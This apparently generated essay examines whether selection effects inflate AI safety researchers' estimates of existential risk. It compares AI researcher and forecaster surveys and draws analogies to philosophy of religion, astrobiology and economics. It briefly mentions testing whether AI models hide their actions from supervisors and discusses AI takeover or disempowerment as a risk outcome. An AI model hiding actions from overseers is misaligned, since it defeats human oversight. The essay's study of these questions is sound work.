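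AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* is another example of self-criticism. It sets out the argument that superhuman AI would come to control the future and then lists gaps in that argument, while allowing that other writers may already have filled some. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised conversations with four researchers, including Shah, who were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and expected the safety problem to be solved "by default". Trammell's model implies that they would have left the subject, but they kept working on it and explained their disagreement. The conversations were only with optimists, so they don't show how common such people are.

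Outside critics have a harder time being heard. Transformer reports that a writer must win "significant trust" from existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, and that working professionally on alignment is not enough. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. A flaw in an argument could therefore go uncorrected for a long time, even if it would be obvious to other machine-learning researchers.

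Bensinger also disputed that MIRI was set up to spread alarm. He said it was founded to bring about human-level AI as fast as possible, and that Yudkowsky concluded this was dangerous only after a few years of examining his own assumption that it would go well. MIRI's first big donor, Peter Thiel, had liked its optimism and stopped giving when he found it too gloomy. If this is accurate, the founders became pessimistic against their financial interest. This history is less informative about people who joined later, because they could read MIRI's conclusions before they applied.

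Some of Bensinger's evidence supports Sempere's argument. Bensinger said academics have a strong incentive to ignore AI catastrophe because papers on it are hard to publish in leading venues. A professor who thinks the whole idea is confused then has no reason to write down why, so outsiders never hear her objection.

Arguments for pessimism may also go unpublished. Someone who worked out an easy way to build a lethal AI would have a strong argument for a high estimate of the risk, but also a good reason to keep it secret. Companies have more ordinary motives for withholding such arguments. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Staff who expected trouble with the company's reviewers could avoid starting a project, so some worrying results may not exist even as private drafts.

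A large number of arguments for AI risk is not suspicious in itself because, as Bensinger pointed out, we would see the same number if the arguments were correct and people had shared them for that reason. Their weight as evidence depends on whether the people who produced them would have looked as hard, and published as readily, if the evidence had pointed the other way. AI Impacts and Christiano give some reason to think that a few of them would have.

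### Developers, forecasters and people who gave up

An engineer who thinks AI will cure diseases and probably won't kill anyone can build it with a clear conscience, while one who expects a catastrophe may refuse. AI developers should therefore be less worried about AI than the graduates companies recruit from.

But a different kind of selection makes developers more worried. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce this belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear it too. People who think AI is overrated would give the lowest risk estimates, but they tend to work on something else.

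In a hypothetical group of 100 graduates, 60 think AI is overrated and put the risk at 1%, 25 optimists think it will be powerful but benign and put the risk at 3%, and 15 pessimists think it will be powerful and dangerous and put the risk at 30%. The average estimate is about 5.9%. Twenty optimists become developers, along with five pessimists who hope to build AI more carefully than others would. Eight other pessimists and two optimists go into safety research. The average estimate is now 8.4% among developers and 24.6% among safety researchers.

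Although four in five of the developers are optimists, their average is still above that of the whole class. An outsider who gives the two professions equal weight, hoping that their biases will cancel, arrives at 16.5%, nearly three times the class average. Neither profession includes any of the 60 people who think AI is overrated. With different numbers, the developers could fall below the class average, so the outsider would need the real numbers to know even whether selection raises or lowers the developers' average.

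Forecasters present the same difficulty, since the most worried of them may leave for safety work. If ten members of a group of 200 put the risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%, the group averages 1.95%. When the ten leave, the average falls by almost half. The median is 1% both before and after they leave, which is a good reason to prefer medians when a few people hold extreme views.

AI as Normal Technology suggests the opposite bias. It says the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and that people worried about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. It also says forecasts largely reflect what people believed when they joined, because so little evidence could settle the question. This seems more plausible for people who forecast AI questions as a hobby than for superforecasters who earned their reputation on elections and wars. Neither claim is supported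 by a count of who joined or left.

Despair can keep people out of safety research as well. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and thinks nobody can change it has little reason to apply for a safety job, especially if she follows advice to choose solvable problems. Her absence lowers the field's average estimate of the risk. The effect is probably small, because few people are that pessimistic, and some who nearly are, like several at MIRI, keep working on safety anyway.

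Published sceptics are a selected group too. A computer scientist who finds AI catastrophe mildly implausible rarely writes an essay about it, so the essays come disproportionately from people who find the idea ridiculous or harmful. Social pressure can push each camp further from the other. AI as Normal Technology says that a high p(doom) has become a way for members of the safety community to show commitment. Bensinger thought that a p(doom) of even 10% could make someone sound crazy in a machine-learning department.

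Even if all these effects balanced, giving the outsider an accurate average, the outsider would still not know the missing reasons. The engineer who stopped at step two may have noticed a mistake that matters to everyone's estimate, and an equally silent optimist at an AI company does not make up for her absence.

### Judging the arguments directly

An outsider can avoid much of the trouble with counting opinions by studying the arguments herself. Bensinger thought this was quite manageable, because people have argued about AI for decades and a few minutes of searching turns up the main points on both sides.

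Finding an argument is easier than judging it. Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) warns that pseudohistory and the more sophisticated kinds of pseudomedicine can sound very convincing to anyone who isn't an expert in the exact subject, even when they are very wrong. Doctors guard against this by not trusting a plausible idea until it has survived many studies. Researchers can test parts of the case for AI risk this way, such as whether models hide their actions from supervisors, but they can't run repeated studies of human extinction.

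How much a reader should trust her own verdict depends on how easily bad arguments persuade her. If sound arguments convince her nine times in ten and unsound ones three times in ten, being convinced by an argument triples her odds that it is sound. She can roughly estimate the second rate by reading a polished argument for a claim that specialists have thoroughly refuted, such as a lost ice-age civilisation, and writing down how convinced she is before she reads the rebuttal.

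She can also use Trammell's model to guide her reading. At the step where she would normally have stopped, she can note her objection and keep going, then look for the best answer to it and for a reply to that answer from someone who stopped at the same step. The AI Impacts list of gaps is useful here. If she finds no good answer, she can keep her objection even if every safety researcher she meets considers it naive. If she finds one, she has learned something she couldn't have learned by polling the researchers.

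The same reasoning applies to the sceptics' books. A long philosophical case that machines can't be truly creative, and so can't threaten us, loses readers in every chapter, and those who finish it tend to agree with each other. Reading either side's case won't reveal what the people who stopped early would have thought of the rest, and finding out would require paying them to read it.

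## Surveys: safety researchers compared with other AI researchers and forecasters

The last two sections used invented people as examples. Surveys give estimates from real people, although each survey selects its respondents in its own way.

### People who work on existential risk

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

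The question did not mention AI. One respondent thought most of the risk came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but wasn't sure it would be bad. The 25% is therefore not quite a p(doom) for AI, though AI was probably the main worry for most of this audience.

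The organisers warned that their respondents were self-selected and had probably already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. One critic said the organisers had partly chosen people who agreed with a particular circle of organisations, given them memos by prominent members of that circle, and then polled them. He guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the event selected for a certain outlook, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos.

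Another commenter named groups outside that circle, including MIRI, Pause AI campaigners and academic machine-learning researchers. Presumably, more guests from MIRI and Pause AI would have raised the average, and more academics would have lowered it. So we can't tell from the narrow guest list whether 25% is too high or too low for the whole field.

Some of the other answers fit poorly with the idea that people exaggerate the risk to attract money to their own work. On average, respondents slightly favoured giving fewer resources to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research. But the critic thought the wording about resources was confusing, and most respondents did want more money for the related problem of people using AI to seize power.

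An older survey defined disaster more broadly. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. When he gave the cause as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present would count as a disaster under this wording if it could have been drastically better still.

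The answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to 98% and 96%. At least four people from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, answered about 10% to both questions, well below the medians. Staff at MIRI, where Bensinger worked, made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. They probably didn't dominate the results, although 17 respondents named no employer.

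Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a similar risk above 10%. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations in 2021, 11 (58%) did so. He thought opinion had partly shifted since then, but also that his original claim may have been wrong. He also noticed that people with high estimates left many more substantive comments. Someone who read only the comments would have thought the group more pessimistic than it was, which may help to explain how an insider could overestimate his colleagues' pessimism.

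A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions had notably lower averages. One of the three covered AI researchers in general, so its lower average is unsurprising.

Interviews can select participants even more strongly than surveys. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published videos of twelve current and former employees of large AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledged that it had approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff were overrepresented. The videos give the interviewees'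 reasons but don't show how many of their colleagues share them.

### Published AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest in a series of surveys that began in 2016. The team collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

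These researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline. Across three versions of it, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

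In 2023 the median on the same question was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median doubled to 10% in the later survey, but the mean rose by only about two points. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small change in the sample can move a median from 5% to 10%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, so some of the change may come from who replied.

Few of these researchers think there is no danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

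AI researchers also don't usually rank extinction as their main worry. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes, which she sees every week.

Forecasts about AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also discusses another team's experiment, in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000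 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents said 5% when they meant a tiny probability. A person who believes in a risk of 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many other respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too had meant a fraction of a percent. This seems a good defence of the claim that researchers take the risk seriously, but a weaker defence of the exact number, because the lightning experiment suggests that people's sense of what counts as a small probability shifts easily.

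The survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team collected addresses. Its respondents answered in December 2024, fourteen months before the Summit attendees, so some of the gap between the two groups may be due to what happened in AI in between. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the December 2024 survey, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34% chose faster progress. The two questions are too different to show that opinion has changed.

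An outsider who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may just get these surveys' results again. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human respondents in 2023. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models are much like the guru's followers in Goldman's example, and their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence from the human surveys.

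### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of specialists, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as computer scientists, economists and technologists. It also puts its questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

The institute asked the panel to estimate, under two scenarios, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In the scenario where progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the scenario where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%.

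Two experts can therefore agree about how dangerous a given AI would be and still report very different overall risks, because they expect different AI. An overall estimate for 2100 would presumably lie between 2% and 10%. Calculating it would require the probability of each scenario, which an earlier round did not clearly measure. In that round, the average expert thought 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP* records an objection that this figure is a guess about other panellists' opinions, not the probability of the scenario, and the institute changed its wording in response.

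Superforecasters on the panel gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave much lower probabilities than specialists did, but they were forecasting far worse outcomes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even lower threshold for a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths or just more than $100 billion in financial losses. It reports that 272 international experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if people carried on as usual.

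### Which numbers can be compared

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees who allowed publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Future drastically less valuable because AI does not do what its deployers intended | No deadline | Median 30%, mean about 40% |
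| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 published AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Published AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, after slow progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
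| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, after rapid progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Such as over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025–2030, business as usual | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |

Only the AI Impacts surveys have a question in common, but the Summit survey is close enough to the December 2024 survey for a rough comparison. The Summit survey included disasters from every cause, which raises its figure, but only those up to 2100, which lowers it. The deadline probably makes little difference, because in 2023 the researchers asked only about the next hundred years also gave a median of 5%. Taken at face value, the median Summit attendee's estimate gives odds of 1 to 3, three times the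 median AI researcher's odds of 1 to 9.

The panel's 10% and the researchers' 10% are estimates of different outcomes, so they should not be read as agreement. A permanent AI takeover that kills nobody counts only under the AI Impacts question, while an AI-designed plague that kills 15% of humanity, after which the survivors recover, counts only under the panel's. Bensinger's 30% includes futures in which everyone is alive and comfortable. The 272 experts' figures can't be compared with any of the extinction estimates, because a severe financial loss could meet their threshold.

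The panel's results suggest that safety researchers might be more worried because they expect powerful AI sooner. The median Summit attendee gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of 2025's job roles by 2033. Attendees who expected it sooner also tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only 0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates, and the rest comes from other disagreements or noise.

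### Selection inside the surveys

The AI Impacts results let us estimate how much selection it would take to produce the Summit's median. Of the 2024 respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. If a safety organisation hired at random from the AI researchers in the first group, about half of its recruits would put the risk at 25% or more. The median recruit would therefore say about 25%, the same as the median Summit attendee, before learning anything in the job.

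The exact match is partly luck, since the questions differ and some Summit attendees answered below 10%. It also doesn't prove that selection produced the Summit median, because a year of alarming experiments could have moved the same people from 10% to 25%. But it shows that a fairly mild filter would be enough to produce it. The Summit median alone gives an outsider little reason to think safety researchers have seen something other AI researchers have missed.

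The same data also show that people outside the safety community hold high estimates. About 390 of the AI researchers gave 25% or more, compared with roughly 30 people at the Summit. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest". If the share was similar in 2024, researchers with that interest would make up fewer than half of the 390, even if all of them gave 25% or more.

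AI Impacts has examined whether people who think more about the subject give higher estimates. In 2023 it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning they had at most talked about it a few times, gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

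The equal medians are weaker evidence than they look. The whole sample includes the people who had thought little about the subject, which brings the two medians closer, and a round figure like 5% can hide a modest difference. Still, interest in the subject can't explain why the typical AI researcher answers 5%, because people without that interest give the same answer.

This result doesn't settle why safety researchers are so much more worried. If thinking about superhuman machines reliably made people pessimistic, pessimism should rise more steeply from the respondents who had thought about them least to those who had thought most. The weak rise suggests that thinking either changes few minds or alarms some people and reassures others. In both cases, a field that recruited mainly from the alarmed would have a high average level of worry. People may also learn much less from occasional thought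 over many years than from full-time research, which the survey didn't measure.

In Severin Field's 2025 survey, the least worried AI experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. This doesn't directly contradict the evidence above, because familiarity with the safety community's terms partly measures whose essays a researcher has read. A researcher can think about superhuman machines for a decade without reading the safety literature, and may know a great deal about how models acquire goals without knowing the community's terms for it.

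Even if familiarity with safety concepts correlated perfectly with worry, either could have caused the other. In a hypothetical survey of 100 experts, 40 know the concepts and put the risk at 20%, while 60 don't know them and put it at 5%. Perhaps all 100 started at 5%, and 40 raised their estimates because of what they learned in a course that happened to teach the concepts. Or perhaps 40 were already at 20% and looked up the concepts because they were worried. The survey results would be the same in either case.

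Teaching the concepts to the other 60 would help distinguish the two histories. Their estimates should rise towards 20% if the course caused the 40's worry, but might stay at 5% if worry led the 40 to the concepts. Asking the original 100 when they learned the concepts and what they believed beforehand would help a little, but people often misremember their old opinions, and a one-time survey can't check their answers. Both histories are probably partly true, because worried people read more and what they read can worry them further.

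### People who did not answer

Non-response is a separate problem from selection into AI safety. Even a survey that included every safety researcher could mislead about the field's reasons for worry, because people who were already worried may have been more likely to join. Surveying AI researchers in general could avoid that problem, but the results would still be skewed if unworried researchers were less likely to respond.

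Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's framing and discussed complaints that effective altruism's concern with speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination. If many researchers who share that view refuse to answer, the published estimates are too high.

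AI Impacts thinks this effect is small. As precautions, it writes to each researcher individually, pays respondents about $50, and in 2023 described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the extinction questions had annoyed many people, more of them should have quit on reaching those questions.

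Those checks work best for researchers who had never heard of the survey. The 2016 edition was among the most widely discussed papers of 2017, and the invitations linked to earlier editions, so the survey's most determined critics would have recognized it. AI Impacts replies that opinions stayed much the same after it expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023 and reached many people who couldn't have taken part before. In 2022 it also sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including MIRI's, and each combination got a response rate of 8% to 9%, though it admits this was not a careful experiment.

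Some groups responded less often than others. In 2023, women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher risk estimates than average, so a sample with a proportionate share of them would have produced a higher average estimate.

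Nobody knows how many people refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they weren't taking part, and only 12 did. Two mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as advocacy for slowing AI. AI Impacts suggests from this that refusals on principle could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, but considers that unlikely.

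If 10% of non-respondents refused on principle, they would make up 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023, when about 85% didn't respond. Suppose all of them would have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered. The true median would be the answer given by the respondent at about the 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, that answer was also 5%, so the median would not change. The mean would fall from 16.2% to 14.8%.

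A much larger boycott could mean that the true median was 1% rather than 10%. A quarter of the respondents in 2024 put the risk at 1% or less, so about a third of all the researchers invited, or 37% of those who didn't respond, would have to be people who refused to take part and would have said zero. That seems implausible for a survey with a vague invitation and a $50 payment, but the answers alone can't rule it out when only 10% responded. AI Impacts has suggested paying some people much more than $50, to see whether those who answer only for the larger sum are less worried.

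## Other fields: specialists who believed before they entered

Surveys of AI researchers can't show how much of safety researchers' worry came before their work and how much came from it. Other fields also attract people who already hold the belief their field examines, and some have better records of what their members believed than a one-time poll provides. For each field, an outsider would like to know what people believed when they entered, how their views later changed, whether informed people outside the specialism agree, and whether anything in the world has tested the belief.

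### Philosophy of religion

Most academic philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports the first PhilPapers survey, which 931 philosophers completed in 2009. Of these, 14.6% accepted or leaned towards theism and 72.8% accepted or leaned towards atheism. Forty-seven respondents named philosophy of religion as a speciality. Skeptic Ink (2013) quotes a comparison that leaves out answers other than theism and atheism, such as agnosticism. In it, 20.87% of the specialists were atheists, against 86.78% of everyone else, so about 79% of the specialists and 13% of the others were theists.

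Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with 1,785 philosophers, of whom 18.9% were theists. Among those who took a side, theists made up 78% of the specialists in religion and 17% of the rest. Including the specialists who took neither side lowers the 78% to 69.5%, according to the newsletter essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*. The overall rise from 14.6% to 18.9% came from a broader sample. At departments like those in the first survey, the share of theists fell slightly, to 12.5%.

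Specialists in other areas of philosophy also differ from their colleagues, but rarely by this much. The average gap across all the questions in the 2009 survey was about 9 percentage points, compared with 66 on the question about God. If nobody ever changed their mind, theists would have to be about 17 times as likely as atheists to choose philosophy of religion to produce the 2020 figures. That isn't absurd, since a believer has an obvious reason to spend a career on arguments for God, while an atheist may have little interest in studying something they think doesn't exist.

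People who study the subject may discover good reasons to believe, or they may have chosen it because they already believed. A Skeptic Ink blogger considers both explanations and strongly suspects the second. Bourget and Chalmers concluded only that specialists in philosophy hold distinctive opinions, and left open whether those opinions are more often correct.

Some philosophers answered both surveys, which gives a rough idea of how often professional philosophers change their minds about God. Over the eleven years, the share of theists in this group went from 10.1% to 10.7%, and that of atheists from 78.6% to 77.2%. Opposite switches may have cancelled out, and most of the group did not specialise in religion. Still, if the specialists were about as steady as their colleagues, a 66-point gap is unlikely to have opened after they got their jobs, though it could have opened while they were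 students.

De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked graduate students and academics in philosophy of religion what had led them to the field, what they believed, and how their beliefs had changed, especially since they became philosophers. She concluded that factors such as upbringing and personal experience definitely influence their philosophical attitudes and, more tentatively, that this should worry them. She thought her respondents had probably understated these influences, because philosophers like to believe that arguments guide them and because nobody notices every cause of their own opinions.

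Study does convert some people. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* names Edward Feser and Antony Flew as philosophers who became theists through studying the arguments, and its author claims to be a less prominent example. But famous converts are poor evidence of whether study more often leads philosophers to faith or away from it, since one who slowly loses her faith while teaching the arguments may never write a book about it.

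Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, argue that the field is too partisan, too polemical and too narrow, and that people often judge its work by religious standards instead of philosophical ones. They blame cognitive bias and group influence, which they trace to the emotional and social side of religion. As part of their evidence, they cite a psychology experiment in which people who disagreed about whether capital punishment deters crime read data that either supported or contradicted their own view. Both camps examined the opposing theory more critically. De Cruz cites later studies of philosophers of religion in which theists reacted more favourably to arguments for God and atheists to arguments against.

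The philosopher Tyler Dalton McNabb replies that Draper and Nichols give little evidence for their claims. He objects to their treating defences of certain theistic positions as signs of bias, because in his experience of sharing the Gospel, people who aren't committed theists can find those positions plausible too. But people who stop to discuss the Gospel are not a random sample. In Daily Nous' *The Apologetics Charge Against Philosophy of Religion*, Dean Zimmerman of Rutgers calls it unrealistic and unfair to demand that philosophers of religion start with no idea of what the answer will be, because nobody demands this in other parts of philosophy. He has a point, and anyone who expects AI safety researchers to have entered their field without opinions should likewise expect this of machine-learning professors.

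*On Epistemic Partisanship* (2021) offers a more technical defence, arguing that people with different prior probabilities can reasonably respond to the same awkward evidence in different ways, so the pattern Draper and Nichols describe need not involve bias. Suppose a believer gives God's existence a 90% probability and a sceptic gives it 10%. Both read about an earthquake that kills thousands of children, and both consider it twice as probable if there is no God. The believer should drop to about 82% and the sceptic to about 5%, and the believer will still look stubborn to the sceptic even though both have reasoned correctly.

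This defends the believer's rationality, but if specialists differ from their colleagues mainly in their priors, a poll of them mostly measures those priors. As with safety researchers, an outsider would learn more from the drop from 90% to 82% than from the 82% itself.

The other philosophers are a flawed comparison group. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that students often see philosophy as hostile to religion, so believers stay away and the profession becomes more secular, which makes it look more hostile to later students. Many of the atheists in the survey also work on subjects such as the philosophy of language and may have spent little time on arguments about God. Both groups are self-selected, and an outsider can't treat the views of either as what people would believe if they had all studied the arguments. She also has no observation that settles whether God exists.

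### Astrobiology

In 1964, according to ZME Science, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson remarked that astrobiology had yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists, and it still hasn't. People who think there is no life beyond Earth seem unlikely to spend their careers looking for it, so one might expect astrobiologists to be far more confident than other scientists that aliens exist.

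Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, using four surveys run between February and June 2024. Three asked astrobiologists whether basic, complex and intelligent life probably exists beyond Earth. The fourth, according to the team's dataset, *Surveys on existence of extraterrestrial life*, asked other scientists about extraterrestrial life of any kind. Durham University, where Vickers works, says those scientists included biologists and physicists.

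Astrobiologists and other scientists gave almost the same answer about basic life. Fast Feed's *Does Extraterrestrial Life Exist?* reports that 86.6% of the astrobiologists agreed about basic life, 12% were neutral and 2% disagreed. Of the other scientists, 88.4% agreed. Fewer astrobiologists agreed about complex life (67.4%) and intelligent life (58.2%).

Astrobiologists agreed slightly less often than outsiders that alien life exists, though they should have agreed more often if the field admitted only believers. The most likely explanation is that both groups rely on the same fact, the enormous number of planets, which people can appreciate without training in astrobiology. But similar averages can also hide two influences that cancel out. Suppose 95% of new astrobiologists believe in alien life, and some change their minds after learning how hard it is to get from chemistry to a living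 cell. The field could end up at 87% even though it had selected its members for belief.

Selection also could not have raised agreement much, because 88% of outsiders already held the belief. Even a field that admitted only believers would exceed them by just 12 points. In the AI Impacts survey, only 26% of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 25% or more, so admitting only people with that view could raise the share by 74 points. The astrobiology result is therefore weak evidence that people who enter a field for its subject hold ordinary opinions about it. It is not evidence that those opinions are right, since both groups are reasoning from one inhabited planet.

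A later survey is more reassuring about astrobiologists' judgment. In 2025 astronomers announced promising signs of life in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b, which headlines called the strongest evidence so far. *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026) reports that fewer than 7% of astrobiologists in a poll of nearly 500 scientists believed the claim. Most astrobiologists expect life to exist somewhere beyond Earth, and a discovery would greatly help their funding, but they didn't accept weak evidence for it, so they are not blind followers in Goldman's sense.

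Astrobiologists may also reject shaky claims to protect their field's reputation, so this result doesn't show that they are impartial. A similar test would still be useful in AI safety. Someone could show safety researchers alarming experiments, some badly designed, and see whether they trust the good ones more. If they found all of them equally convincing, their pessimism would deserve less weight, however well they explained their fears.

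### Economics

Economists have studied a similar problem in their own students, and their studies offer the clearest method for separating selection from training. Textbook economics often assumes that people pursue their own interests, and researchers wanted to know whether the subject attracts selfish students or makes students selfish.

Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people money that they could keep or put into a shared fund that benefited the whole group. In *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981), they reported that economics graduate students contributed an average of 20%, compared with 49% for other participants. This shows that the groups differed, but not when the difference arose. A finding that safety researchers have high estimates of the risk has the same limitation.

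In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had Cornell students play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Students of other subjects cooperated more as they approached graduation, while economics majors hardly changed.

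That pattern suggests that economics teaching interferes with a normal process of growing up, but it could also come from selective exit. The first-years and final-years were different people, so if the most generous students found economics unpleasant and switched to history, the final-year economists would look selfish even if no lecture had influenced them. Comparing students at different stages of a degree can't rule this out.

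Frank and his colleagues therefore also questioned students at the start and end of a single term. They asked, for example, whether the students would return a lost envelope containing $100, and whether they would report a billing error in their favour. One group took introductory microeconomics with a game theorist, another took it with a specialist in the economic development of Maoist China, and a comparison group took astronomy. The game theorist's students moved furthest towards selfish or cynical answers, and the astronomy students moved least.

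This is much better evidence that teaching matters, because it starts from what students said when they arrived and allows for changes that happen to everyone over a term. Its weakness is that students had nothing at stake when they said whether they would keep an envelope. Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen (1996) left real envelopes in classrooms, each stamped, addressed and containing $10 in cash. People returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes. Perhaps economics had taught the Cornell students to sound selfish, or to admit to things that others would also do but not admit.

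In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003), Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier studied real donation decisions by University of Zurich students over several years. Each semester, the university asks students whether they want to give to two funds, 7 francs for loans to needy students and 5 francs for foreign students. New students decide before they have attended a lecture. Frey and Meier found that economics students gave less often than others, but that the gap already existed in the first semester and did not grow as they studied. They attributed it to selection, mainly among students who had chosen the business side of the subject.

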